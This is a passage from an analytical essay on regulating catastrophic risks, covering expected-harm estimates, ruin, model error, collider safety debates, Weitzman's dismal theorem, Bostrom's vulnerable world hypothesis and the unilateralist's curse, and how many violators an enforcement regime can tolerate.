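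The average is even harder to estimate if the tail is slightly fatter. If each tenfold increase in deaths were only five times rarer, the billion-death accident would account for half of the total, and adding a row for ten billion deaths would more than double it. Ten billion deaths would exceed the world's population, but the record provides no other upper limit. An enforcer has to estimate the worst case from other evidence, such as how easily a pathogen spreads and what share of infected people it kills.

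Multiplying probability by harm still makes sense despite both problems, but the figures have to come from something other than a count of past disasters.

### Losses that end the game

A more fundamental objection is that ruin is permanent. A civilisation that destroys itself can't profit from later good years, just as a gambler who loses everything has nothing left to bet. Suppose a technology makes a civilisation 5% richer each year but has a 1% annual chance of destroying it. The average wealth of 1,000 such civilisations grows by about 4% a year, but after 500 years only about seven of them are left.

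People who live in only one of the 1,000 have no reason to be pleased with that average, though an investor with a share in all of them might be.

Taleb and colleagues conclude that cost-benefit analysis does not apply to ruin. They reason that permanent destruction does infinite harm, so any nonzero chance of it outweighs every finite benefit. They would therefore forbid an action with a suspected risk of global ruin unless scientists were nearly certain that it was safe, and would put the burden of proof on its proponents. The much milder Rio Declaration, which they quote, says only that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage.

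They limit their principle to harm that is both global and irreversible. Someone who crosses a road carelessly may die, but the harm does not spread to everyone else, so they say the principle would not keep people at home. They would leave small-scale nuclear power to ordinary risk management, since the harm from an accident stays local, but would severely restrict genetically modified crops, which can spread. The verdict on crops depends on whether a modified plant could cause worldwide ruin, which biologists would have to determine because a theorem about gamblers cannot establish it.

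The principle can fail to guide a choice when the loss is infinite. Rendall (2017) points out in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* that if the destruction of the planet were infinitely bad, both cutting greenhouse-gas emissions and increasing them would have infinite expected harm. Burning more fuel could cause runaway warming, but cutting emissions could conceivably cause a depression, then militarist governments and then a nuclear war. The second outcome is far less likely, but any nonzero probability of an infinite loss makes the expected harm infinite. Rendall proposes treating the loss as enormous but finite, so that probabilities matter again.

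Taleb and colleagues also bring probabilities back into their argument when they treat some risks as practically zero because nature has survived trillions of similar variations. This seems sensible, but it depends on judging how likely ruin is.

Ruin becomes certain over time if the annual risk stays fixed at 1%, or at any other level above zero. But if the risk began at 0.1% a year and halved every decade, the total risk over all future time would be only about 2%. The practical lesson is to count the lost future as part of the loss and to prefer policies under which the risk keeps falling. Most pandemics would not end civilisation, so ruin matters for them only because of the small chance that one would.

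### When the estimate is less reliable than the event

Suppose that a committee studies an experiment and reports a 1 in a billion chance of catastrophe. Ord and colleagues explain that this is really the chance of catastrophe if the committee's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument being sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

They suppose a 1 in 1,000 chance that the committee's argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe with a flawed argument is then one in a million, which is 1,000 times the committee's figure. On these numbers, if a catastrophe happened, it would almost certainly be because the committee was wrong.

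Serious mistakes are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also describe the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test. The bomb's designers had overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7, so it released 15 megatons of energy instead of the predicted four to eight, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

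The same correction applies to enforcement. Suppose experts put the chance that an illegal experiment starts a pandemic at 1 in 10 million. If there is a 1% chance that they have misunderstood the pathogen and the risk is really 1 in 1,000, the overall risk is about 1 in 100,000. The expected harm per experiment rises from $1 million to about $100 million.

When the estimated probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion, the true probability could be much higher but hardly any lower. The chance that the estimate is too high therefore does not offset the chance that it is too low, as it could if the estimate were 30%.

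The method's weak point is its estimate of the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument fails, which is usually little better than a guess. Many flaws in a paper leave its conclusion correct, and an experiment may be safe even if the proof of its safety is worthless. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that this chance is the hardest number to estimate, and they recommend making several independent arguments for safety, so that if one fails, another may still hold. An enforcer could likewise ask two teams to assess a pathogen separately, although this would help less if both teams had been trained in the same theory.

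Very small estimates should therefore carry little weight by themselves. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist said in a talk that the odds of a black-hole disaster at CERN's Large Hadron Collider were below 10^-40. People make mistakes too often, in physics and in every other field, to justify that much confidence.

### The collider and the bomb

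Physicists had faced the same questions before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York in 2000. Some people feared it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Two groups of physicists gave theoretical reasons to think this impossible. Similar collisions involving cosmic rays had not destroyed the Moon or the stars, and the groups also used this fact to calculate upper limits on the risk.

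One group put the risk over the collider's ten-year life below 2 in 100 million and called this "a safe and stringent upper bound". In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) multiplied that bound by the six billion people then alive and got up to 120 expected deaths. He doubted that anyone would have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The other group had said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, it withdrew the remark and revised its most cautious limit to about 1 in 100,000, which still allows for about 60,000 expected deaths.

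The limits were also less strict than they looked. The calculation based on the Moon set its limit at the risk where cosmic rays would have created one dangerous strangelet, on average, during the Moon's life. The Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving that level of risk, so its survival is weak evidence that the risk is lower. By the rule of three, a limit with 95% confidence would be three times higher.

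Expected harm was a better guide here than the intuition that 2 in 100 million is practically nothing, because multiplying the upper limit by the world's population showed how weak the reassurance was. The leader of the panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called this multiplication "absurd". The physicists believed the true risk to be zero, and if so, the multiplication greatly exaggerates the expected harm. Kent agreed that the true risk might well be zero, but he objected that people had presented the limits as sufficient reassurance without the theory. He argued that one should judge a limit alone by asking whether one would go ahead if the risk were really that high.

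Arthur Compton, a leading physicist in the American atomic bomb project, reportedly told the novelist Pearl Buck in a 1959 interview that he would have stopped the first bomb tests if the chance of igniting the atmosphere or the oceans had been above three in a million, and that the calculated risk was slightly lower. With a little over two billion people alive in 1945, that limit comes to about 7,000 expected deaths. Someone might defend accepting that risk to end a war that was killing far more people. However, Kent found no such probability in the scientists' analysis, which had concluded only that a runaway reaction was unreasonable to expect. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

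A numerical limit is of little use if nobody can tell which side of it the risk is on.

### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2008), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that the expected harm of a catastrophe might have no finite value. Scientists have to estimate from limited data how the climate responds to greenhouse gases, and the uncertainty that remains after they have learned from the data gives the distribution of possible losses a fatter tail.

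The mathematics combines the fat tail with the idea that money is worth more to the poor. Let C be future consumption as a fraction of today's. In a standard model, an extra dollar is worth C^(−η), where η measures how quickly its value rises as people get poorer. If η is 2, a dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved. The amount that society should give up now to secure one more dollar in the future is

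M = β × E[C^(−η)]

where β is a discount for delay and E means the average over all possible futures. The dismal theorem is that M is infinite when the tail is fat enough.

For example, suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that consumption halves, and that each further halving is one-third as likely but makes a dollar four times as valuable. Each step then adds 4/3 as much to the average value of a dollar as the step before it. The sum grows without limit because worse futures don't become unlikely quickly enough to make up for how bad they are.

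Taken literally, the theorem would justify giving up almost everything today to make the future slightly safer. Nordhaus (2010) replied that it holds only under limited conditions on the uncertainty and on people's aversion to risk. According to Rendall, Nordhaus also thought that a climate catastrophe would require several unlikely things together: a climate unusually sensitive to emissions, unusually severe damage, and governments that ignored the danger signs as they appeared. The point about governments applies better to slow warming than to a pathogen, which may spread around the world before any government can change its policy.

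Robert Pindyck replied in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that the value of an extra dollar cannot rise without limit. If that value has a ceiling, the average is finite however fat the tail is, and a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one.

The ceiling removes the infinity, but the result then depends on how high the ceiling is set. In the halving example, the possibility of catastrophe adds only about 2% to M if a dollar can never be worth more than 100 times its present value, adds about 22% if the ceiling is a million times, and nearly doubles M if it is a billion times. Nobody has a good way to choose among these ceilings, because the choice depends on how much a dollar would matter to people in a world close to extinction.

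Weitzman (2011) told his critics that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular formalism. Rendall therefore reads him as claiming that the losses may be large enough to dominate the decision, not that they are literally infinite. Weitzman also compared the policymaker to a homeowner with two equally credible advisers, one who thinks fire insurance is essential and one who thinks it is a waste of money. It would be foolish for the homeowner to decide by tossing a coin.

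In Rendall's version of this example, a homeowner thinks there is a 60% chance that the annual risk of fire is 1 in 10,000 and a 40% chance that it is 1 in 1,000. Cover of $500,000 is then worth about $230 a year, so a premium of $200 is a good buy. The adviser the homeowner thinks is more likely to be right would value the cover at only $50 a year. The $230 is ordinary expected harm, averaged over both estimates of the risk rather than based only on the more likely one.

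### More than one catastrophe

The analysis so far has treated each catastrophe as if the whole budget were available to prevent it. Martin and Pindyck (2014) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that a government cannot always assess catastrophes one at a time, even if it knows every probability and loss. They measure the benefit of averting a catastrophe as the largest share of consumption that society would permanently give up to avoid it, and the cost as the permanent tax needed to pay for prevention.

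A society might face five unrelated catastrophes. Averting any one of them alone would be worth 20% of consumption and would cost 15% of remaining consumption. Each project would pass a cost-benefit test on its own, but carrying out all five would leave society with only 44% of its consumption. If η, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, is 2, Martin and Pindyck's model implies that society should avert two of the catastrophes and accept the other three. Averting all five would be slightly worse than averting none.

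Paying for one project makes people poorer, so paying for the next one hurts more. In the other direction, when η is above 1, the presence of other dangers raises the value of averting any single catastrophe, because people expect to be poorer and so have more to fear from another loss. Martin and Pindyck give an example with three catastrophes, where averting one of them has by far the largest surplus of benefit over cost. If the government could avert only one, it should choose that one, but the best policy is to avert the other two instead.

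This matters much less when enforcement is cheap. Even the $1 billion a year for an inspectorate in the earlier example is about 0.001% of the world's annual output, and Martin and Pindyck agree that ordinary cost-benefit analysis works for a few projects of that size. The problem would become real if preventing violations required surveillance or restrictions that cost everyone several per cent of their income, or if there were thousands of smaller programmes, because their costs would add up.

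### Correcting the figures

Most of these objections are compatible with expected harm if the calculation uses the right numbers. The American judge Richard Posner took this view in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), which argued that society neglects catastrophic risks and that cost-benefit analysis can help to correct the neglect. When nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe, Posner suggested calculating the probability implied by the government's current spending, which may differ from the true one. If the government spends $10 million a year to eliminate the risk of a $10 trillion pandemic, the spending makes sense on expected harm only if the annual risk is at least one in a million. Officials who think the risk is nearer 1 in 1,000 can then see that they are spending far too little.

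In practice, the errors tend to leave people with too little protection against rare catastrophes. *Underprotection of Unpredictable Statistical Lives Compared to Predictable Ones* (Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton‐Barratt, 2017) compares deaths that planners can forecast fairly accurately with deaths that probably won't happen but might happen in large numbers. A factory whose fumes kill one person every year and a laboratory with an annual one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people both cause one expected death a year. The factory's victims appear in the statistics, while a director who runs the laboratory for 30 years has a 99.997% chance of never seeing a death.

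Lipsitch and colleagues attribute the weaker protection partly to common statistical methods, which tend to underestimate low probabilities, and partly to rational incentives to act as if the risk were smaller than it is. They find no ethical reason for the difference and call it a market failure that governments could correct with regulation or compulsory liability insurance.

Better figures may be slow to arrive, however. Undark reported that estimates of the risk of a laboratory-caused pandemic vary widely, and that some experts think the existing data cannot produce a reliable one. Refusing to estimate the risk would leave the estimate implicit, as with the tax on oil wells, but an official could use a range spanning several orders of magnitude to justify almost any budget they already wanted.

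### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Relying on expected harm can also lead to prohibiting too much. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) describes the objection known as "Pascal's mugging". If tiny probabilities count, anyone can get almost anything prohibited by claiming that it might cause a large enough loss. The name comes from Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal bliss makes it worth trying to believe in God.

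Making the loss finite does not fully solve this problem. Kent estimated very roughly that if humanity kept its present numbers for the rest of the Earth's habitable life, its destruction today would mean the loss of 10^17 lives. A 1 in 10^15 chance of extinction would then equal 100 certain deaths in expected harm. An inspector who relied on expected harm could therefore shut down a hospital over a risk that nobody could distinguish from zero.

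Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021) that every way of weighing small chances of enormous gains has an unpleasant consequence. Most people would exchange a policy that is certain to save 1,000 lives for one with a 99% chance of saving 10,000, and then exchange that for one with a slightly smaller chance of saving 100,000. If each exchange multiplies the lives by ten and the chance by 0.99, then after 1,000 exchanges the chance is about 1 in 23,000, and the policy will almost certainly save nobody. Accepting every exchange is therefore reckless, but anyone who stops is refusing an enormous gain to avoid a tiny reduction in the chance of success. The remaining option is to accept that each exchange is an improvement but deny that the whole series is.

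One compromise is to ignore any risk below a certain level. Some people involved in collider policy discussed an "asteroid test", which would accept a new risk of extinction if it were smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, roughly one in a billion a year. Kent objected that an unavoidable danger does not excuse an avoidable one. Few people would excuse an industry that killed 10,000 people a year on the grounds that everyone dies eventually.

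A cut-off is especially dangerous for law enforcement because each violation may fall below it. A regulator who ignored every risk under 1 in 10,000 would ignore every violation in the first example, although together they carried a 63% risk over a century. Lipsitch and colleagues similarly argue that deaths one decision-maker can't predict may become predictable for society as a whole. Any cut-off should therefore apply to the combined risk from all violations. By that standard, a 1% annual risk of a pandemic is far too large to count as a Pascal's mugging.

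For very small risks, the best test is whether there is a plausible way for the harm to happen. Ord and colleagues consider the worry that their method would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They answer that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. Rendall accepts that such risks may not cancel exactly. For example, someone might have a vague hunch about whether television broadcasts are more likely to attract aliens who destroy the Earth or aliens who save it. He would reserve extreme precaution for the few dangers, such as nuclear war and runaway climate change, with a well-understood mechanism and good evidence that one choice is riskier than the other. A laboratory that grows a transmissible, lethal virus easily passes this test, unlike one that grows yeast.

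The test has to cover enforcement as well, because enforcing a rule might also lead to disaster. Suppose an experiment has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of starting a pandemic and a 1 in 500,000 chance of leading to a vaccine that prevents one just as bad. Banning it would increase the expected harm, because the experiment is twice as likely to prevent a pandemic as to start one. *Responsible precautions for uncertain environmental risks* warns that people overreact to new and ambiguous threats, which can draw money away from larger risks that they already understand.

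### What the objections do to the tolerated rate

Allowing for model error usually lowers the tolerated rate. In the earlier worked example, a 1% chance that the experts have misunderstood the pathogen cuts the rate from 100 violations a year to ten. The rate also falls if an enforcer has been ignoring the future that ruin would destroy, or the fat-tail disasters that have not yet happened. Martin and Pindyck's result can raise the rate if prevention is expensive enough to make society noticeably poorer.

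The rule of three shows only that the best rate of violations is unknown. If the chance of a pandemic per violation could be either 1 in 10 million or 1 in 1,000, the best rate could be either 100 violations a year or one. If both estimates are equally credible, the expected harm averages about $5 billion per violation, and the best rate is between one and two a year rather than halfway between one and 100. It is close to the rate for the higher estimate because that estimate accounts for nearly all of the expected harm.

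Only the claim that ruin is infinitely bad supports a violation rate of zero regardless of what enforcement costs. That claim fails because it would also rule out any enforcement that had the slightest chance of ending in ruin. If losses are finite, zero is the right rate only where complete enforcement is cheap enough, as in the earlier case of the two factories.

A complete ban can be sensible even when preventing every violation would cost too much. Rendall argues that governments should rule out gambles with the survival of humanity, because a fixed rule will give better results than a new calculation each time. His argument is about what the law should permit, not how much an inspectorate should spend on finding people who break it.

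## How many violators a regime can absorb

Some people may go on breaking a ban even if it is absolute. The number of violators a regime can survive depends on how their acts combine with everyone else's.

### Sums, weakest links and best shots

Economists used to assume that the supply of a public good, which everyone enjoys whether or not they paid for it, was the sum of what each person contributed. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, society gets only the smallest individual contribution. If each landowner on a low island builds one stretch of the sea wall, the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. Under the best-shot rule, society gets only the largest contribution. If five teams develop vaccines for the same disease and one works far better than the rest, everyone can use that one and the other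 four add nothing.

Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) applied the same distinction to states. One capable country could deflect an asteroid for everybody. Eradicating polio depends on the countries that do least, because the virus can spread again from anywhere it survives. Slowing climate change depends on the combined efforts of all countries.

Cumulative harm follows the sum rule. If a thousand equal emitters share a limit and one doubles its emissions, the total rises by 0.1%. Threshold harm also depends on the sum, but the damage jumps when the sum reaches a certain level. Single-violation harm is closest to the weakest-link rule, since one careless laboratory can cause the harm that all the others take care to prevent. The best-shot rule matters mainly for defences such as vaccines.

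The weakest-link rule overstates the importance of the worst violator when each violation has only a small chance of causing the catastrophe. Suppose three countries have annual risks of starting a pandemic of 1%, 0.1% and 0.1%, for a total of about 1.2%. Halving the worst country's risk lowers the total to about 0.7%. Halving the risk in both of the others lowers it only to about 1.1%, but under a strict weakest-link rule it would not lower the total at all.

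The rules also affect how many people want to violate. In theory, free riding (leaving others to contribute) should be least common under the weakest-link rule and most common under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found strong support for this in the laboratory. Someone whose lapse would ruin the result for everyone has a good reason not to lapse. This is encouraging for cases where a single violation can cause the harm, but only among people who know about the danger and would mind the result.

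With threshold harm, a country's incentive to comply depends heavily on whether countries know where the threshold is. Suppose ten countries must each make a cut costing $1 billion to avoid a catastrophe that would cost each of them $20 billion. If nine have made the cut, the tenth does better to spend $1 billion than to lose $20 billion, so a treaty only has to assure each country that the others will do their part. Now suppose nobody knows the threshold and each cut lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. A cut is then worth $2 billion to the ten countries together but only $200 million to the country paying for it, so every country is tempted to defect.

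In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett (2012) found the same pattern in a fuller model. Uncertainty about the catastrophe's severity did not affect cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold normally caused coordination to collapse. Whether the distribution had a thin or a fat tail hardly mattered. Fear of an extreme loss can therefore strengthen the case for a treaty without making countries more likely to keep it.

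### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. Nobody can put a ball back. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. That is, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

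The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now, and it has three features. States cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when more than 99% of the population strongly opposes the act. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where countries think their security is at stake. People's motives vary widely. Many act largely for money, power, status or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

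He sorts the possible vulnerabilities into four types, which require very different numbers of people to do something harmful.

| Type | Source of the danger | Bostrom's example | Who has to act harmfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Nuclear bombs made from household materials | Between one group and several hundred people |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain from using their destructive power | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | One state |
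| 2b | Very many actors gain from doing slight damage | A much worse version of global warming | A large share of humanity |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Nobody |

Type 1 includes easy ways to do moderate harm and moderately easy ways to do extreme harm. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build a single bulky nuclear device, Bostrom thinks the great majority of cities might escape destruction. If the same effort produced the pathogen described earlier, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few more years. The world can absorb several successful attacks with the device but none with the pathogen, even though the violators are equally numerous and skilled in both cases.

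In Type 2a, a few powerful actors with ordinary motives could cause a catastrophe. By the mid-1960s, both superpowers could strike back after a surprise nuclear attack, partly because they had submarines, so neither had much to gain by attacking first. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, fear of the other side could have pushed either government into war. Bostrom thinks that making even some of these states more peaceable would help a great deal, because so few are involved.

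For type 2b, he imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a small fraction of their income but devastates civilisation if half the world's population does so. That world could tolerate nearly four billion violators. He suspects, however, that a saving of less than 1% of income would tempt half of humanity, so that world might still be doomed.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

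### One person in a million

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no penalty would deter. In a world of eight billion people, that is more than 8,000. He bases the figure on his judgement of human variety, not on a count. He argues that, for almost any immoral or self-defeating act, some small fraction of people would choose it out of hatred, revenge, greed, delusion or a wish to see what would happen.

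Such people are dangerous only if they also have the means. If one person in a million is destructive and motives are unrelated to skill, the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n, also gives the chance that at least one of n capable people is destructive. With 10,000 capable people the chance is 1%, with a million it is 63%, and with ten million it is nearly 100%. Keeping a dangerous technique within a small profession can therefore reduce this risk in a way that no penalty can. Bostrom similarly argues that in the first few years of a new technique, when perhaps only specialists in one kind of laboratory can use it, closer screening of applicants could noticeably reduce the risk. The calculation understates the risk if a destructive group can recruit specialists or train its own.

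### A few polluters, but not one state

Bostrom's tolerance for violators depends on the kind of harm. In his severe version of global warming, he thinks it is tolerable for a few polluters to "slip through the cracks", because dangerous levels of emissions take time to build up and governments can hold polluters to account afterwards. For a pathogen that could kill billions after one malicious release, he thinks it would be unacceptable for even a single state to lack the means to control its citizens. He includes well-run states that refuse to adopt such controls because they value personal freedom or have a constitutional right to privacy.

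These positions are consistent. Suppose the state that refuses has eight million people. By Bostrom's figure, about eight of them are destructive. If each could release such a pathogen, one would be enough to cause a catastrophe, whereas eight polluters would hardly matter in a world of billions. The danger would also be out of proportion to the country's population, because people who wanted to escape controls elsewhere could move there. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

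However, this conclusion assumes that almost anyone could make the pathogen. If only one resident in 10,000 could, the country would have 800 capable people, and the chance that any of them was destructive would be less than 0.1%. Its neighbours might then reasonably ask it to guard a few laboratories and screen their staff, which is far less than the constant monitoring of everybody that Bostrom considers for the hardest cases.

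### What halving the residual would achieve

Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%. This needs explaining, because halving the number of burglars ought to come close to halving burglaries.

The reasoning is probably as follows. Let K be the number of destructive people needed to devastate civilisation with some future technology. Nobody knows K, so Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. A technology that lets an average person kill a million people might just as well let them kill ten million, 100 million, a billion or everyone. Suppose that K lies somewhere between 1 and 10,000, a range of four orders of magnitude. If there are R destructive people, the chance that they are enough is

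log₁₀(R) / 4

Halving R subtracts log₁₀(2), about 0.3, from the numerator. With four orders of magnitude, the risk therefore falls by 0.3/4, about 7.5 percentage points. With three it would fall by 10 points and with six by 5, which matches Bostrom's range.

The risk always falls by the same number of points, but that fall is a larger share of the risk when there are fewer destructive people to begin with.

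| Destructive people | Risk before | Risk after halving | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 98% | 90% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 67% | 10% |
| 100 | 50% | 42% | 15% |
| 10 | 25% | 17% | 30% |

Bostrom's figure therefore applies to a world where thousands of people are both willing and able. If controls on materials had already reduced that number to ten, reducing it by another five would be well worth the effort.

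The calculation also assumes that everyone who is willing succeeds. Suppose instead that each of 8,000 people has a one-in-a-million chance of success each year, and that one success would cause a catastrophe. The annual risk is then about 0.8%, and halving the group halves the risk, just as with burglars.

Bostrom's answer holds again if nobody knows how likely an attempt is to succeed. Suppose there are 8,000 attempts, all with the same unknown chance of success, which could be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with each order of magnitude equally likely. The risk of at least one success is about 78%, and halving the number of attempts lowers it only to about 71%. His claim is therefore reasonable for an unknown future invention. It is much weaker for a known pathogen, because experts can rule out at least some of that range, and inspectors mostly deal with known materials.

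### Objections to the hypothesis

The hypothesis gives neither a date nor a probability for the black ball. It could be true of a technology that arrives in 300 years, and would then have little bearing on how many illegal laboratories a government should tolerate now. Bostrom accepts that his ideas must be combined with other considerations to yield definite policies. He argues against waiting for a clear warning because international agreements can take decades, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond.

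Jones's point about institutions also applies to the apocalyptic residual. If institutions shape what people have reason to do, the number of people who want a catastrophe depends partly on how societies treat them. Bostrom thinks changing people's motives would help only a little, because some technologies would need just one willing person and no social reform could bring the number to zero. His reply is strong for the worst technologies but weak for those that most people would try to use without success.

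The remedies proposed for stopping violators carry catastrophic risks of their own. Bostrom grants that a world government would be a single point of failure, since a group with a sufficiently bad ideology might capture it, become unstoppable, and prevent any alternative from ever emerging. He leaves open whether stronger policing and global governance would be good overall, and claims only that the hypothesis is an overlooked reason in favour of them.

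### Violators who mean well

A violation can cause a catastrophe even if nobody intends one. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine 20 countries that could each cool the Earth by releasing sulphate particles. If the release would do more harm than good, and each country has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding otherwise, then by the earlier formula the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 64%. Under an agreement forbidding the release, one country that misjudges and violates it can cause the harm even if the other 19 judge correctly.

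In the general model, each actor's estimate of a project's value is the true value plus a random error, and the actor proceeds if the estimate is positive. Estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, so no individual is biased, but the most optimistic actor decides for everybody. If the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, a single actor wrongly proceeds about 16% of the time. With four actors, at least one proceeds about half the time.

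Something like this happened in Australia in 1859. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits, but the one who did was Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who imported a dozen or two to hunt and to remind him of home. Their descendants ruined large areas of farmland.

The 64% figure falls if the governments' decisions are correlated, just as the chance of a catastrophe falls if the outcomes of violations are correlated. If every government relied on the same climate model, the chance that any of them went ahead would be closer to 5%.

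Some well-meaning violators may be as undeterrable as the apocalyptic residual, but they may change their minds. Bostrom and colleagues suggest three ways to use this.

The actors can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone proceeds. This takes time, and they may not know who else is considering the same project. Sharing can also contribute to the harm it is meant to prevent if the information itself is dangerous, as with instructions for making a pathogen. Even well-informed people often still disagree.

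Actors can also become more cautious on their own. Sensible bidders do this at auctions, where the winner is usually whoever has overestimated the prize the most. Each actor asks what the project would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful. In one version of the model, with two actors, each should proceed only if its estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four actors, the threshold rises to one standard deviation. The actors don't need to communicate, but they do need a rough idea of how many others there are, and few people reason so carefully about their own fallibility.

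Scientists can also defer to a group decision they privately disagree with. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975. Deference is harder between countries, because without an international rule, a scientist who obeys national law leaves the decision to the most permissive government. A vote among those able to act may exclude millions of people whom the project would affect, and a country may take part while intending to proceed whatever the result.

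In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but thinks institutions already deal with much of the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch any dangers. He thinks the curse matters most for extreme risks, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. For example, scientists who made flu viruses more transmissible defended their work with internal reviews and assessments by colleagues with similar priorities. Those methods had developed for ordinary research, and nobody had reason to think they could handle the risk of a pandemic.

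A broader objection is that defiance has often done good. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with the same access presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures, and that a historical bias towards obedience may have offset the curse. The LessWrong forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that this bias persists and that a general rule of conformity would slow progress in most fields. Several commenters answered that recent technologies are more likely to have irreversible global effects.

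The objection is persuasive against a general habit of deference but weak against a narrow rule on transmissible pathogens. Unlike the leak of a harmless document, the release of a virus could do serious damage that no later vote can undo.

### Living with some violators

A regime may survive many violations even when a single one could cause a catastrophe. If society will accept at most a 1% chance of catastrophe over a century, the same formula gives the number of violations the regime can absorb.

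| Chance that one violation causes the catastrophe | Violations the regime can absorb in a century |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | About 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | None |

A limit of zero violations is therefore right only when each violation is quite likely to succeed. Many people who try to cause mass destruction fail. Bostrom mentions that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them, yet neither is known to have killed anyone with either kind. Their record is only weak evidence about a future group with better tools.

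Violators also differ in ability, so an inspectorate that can't stop everyone can concentrate on the most capable. It might overlook amateurs who modify yeast without a licence and spend its time on trained virologists with the right equipment. It can only do this temporarily if techniques are improving. Bostrom is suspicious of tools that let amateurs do what once required a professional laboratory, and doubts that hobbies such as making houseplants glow are worth the danger.

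A ban can also be useful if it only delays the catastrophe. Suppose that 20 laboratories are illegally pursuing a dangerous technique and each has a 5% chance of finding it in any year. On average, the first success will come after about a year and a half. If enforcement closes 16 of the 20, the average wait rises to more than five years. If a good vaccine is three years away, the closures raise the chance that it arrives first from about 5% to 54%, even though four laboratories are still breaking the law.

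Scientists sometimes defend dangerous work by saying that somebody else would do it anyway. Bostrom replies that a researcher who made no difference to the date of a discovery would be wasting time and money. But bringing the discovery forward by even a month can matter if each month until defences are ready carries a significant risk.

But delay helps only if defences are developed in the meantime. A ban that also stopped vaccine research could delay the weapon and the vaccine equally, gaining only time. For some weapons there may never be an adequate defence, and Bostrom accepts that slowing their development doesn't solve the problem. He therefore favours holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, such as outbreak monitoring and air filtration.

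Defences can help a regime absorb violators. If one country harbours an illegal laboratory, a vaccine from any other country might contain what escapes from it, even though perfect compliance in all of them would not. Protection of this kind follows the best-shot rule, meaning that it depends on the single most successful effort, and free riding is most common under this rule. Each country that could develop the vaccine has a reason to wait for another to pay for it, and if they all wait, the world can absorb fewer violators than its planners expected.

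## What inspection and surveillance can achieve, and what they cost

Vaccines take years to develop, and in the meantime a regime has to find violators before they do harm. Inspections can catch some violators and discourage others. It is hard to predict how well inspections will work because laboratories and inspectors react to each other. Laboratories are more likely to break a rule if they expect no visit, and inspectors make fewer visits if they expect to find nothing.

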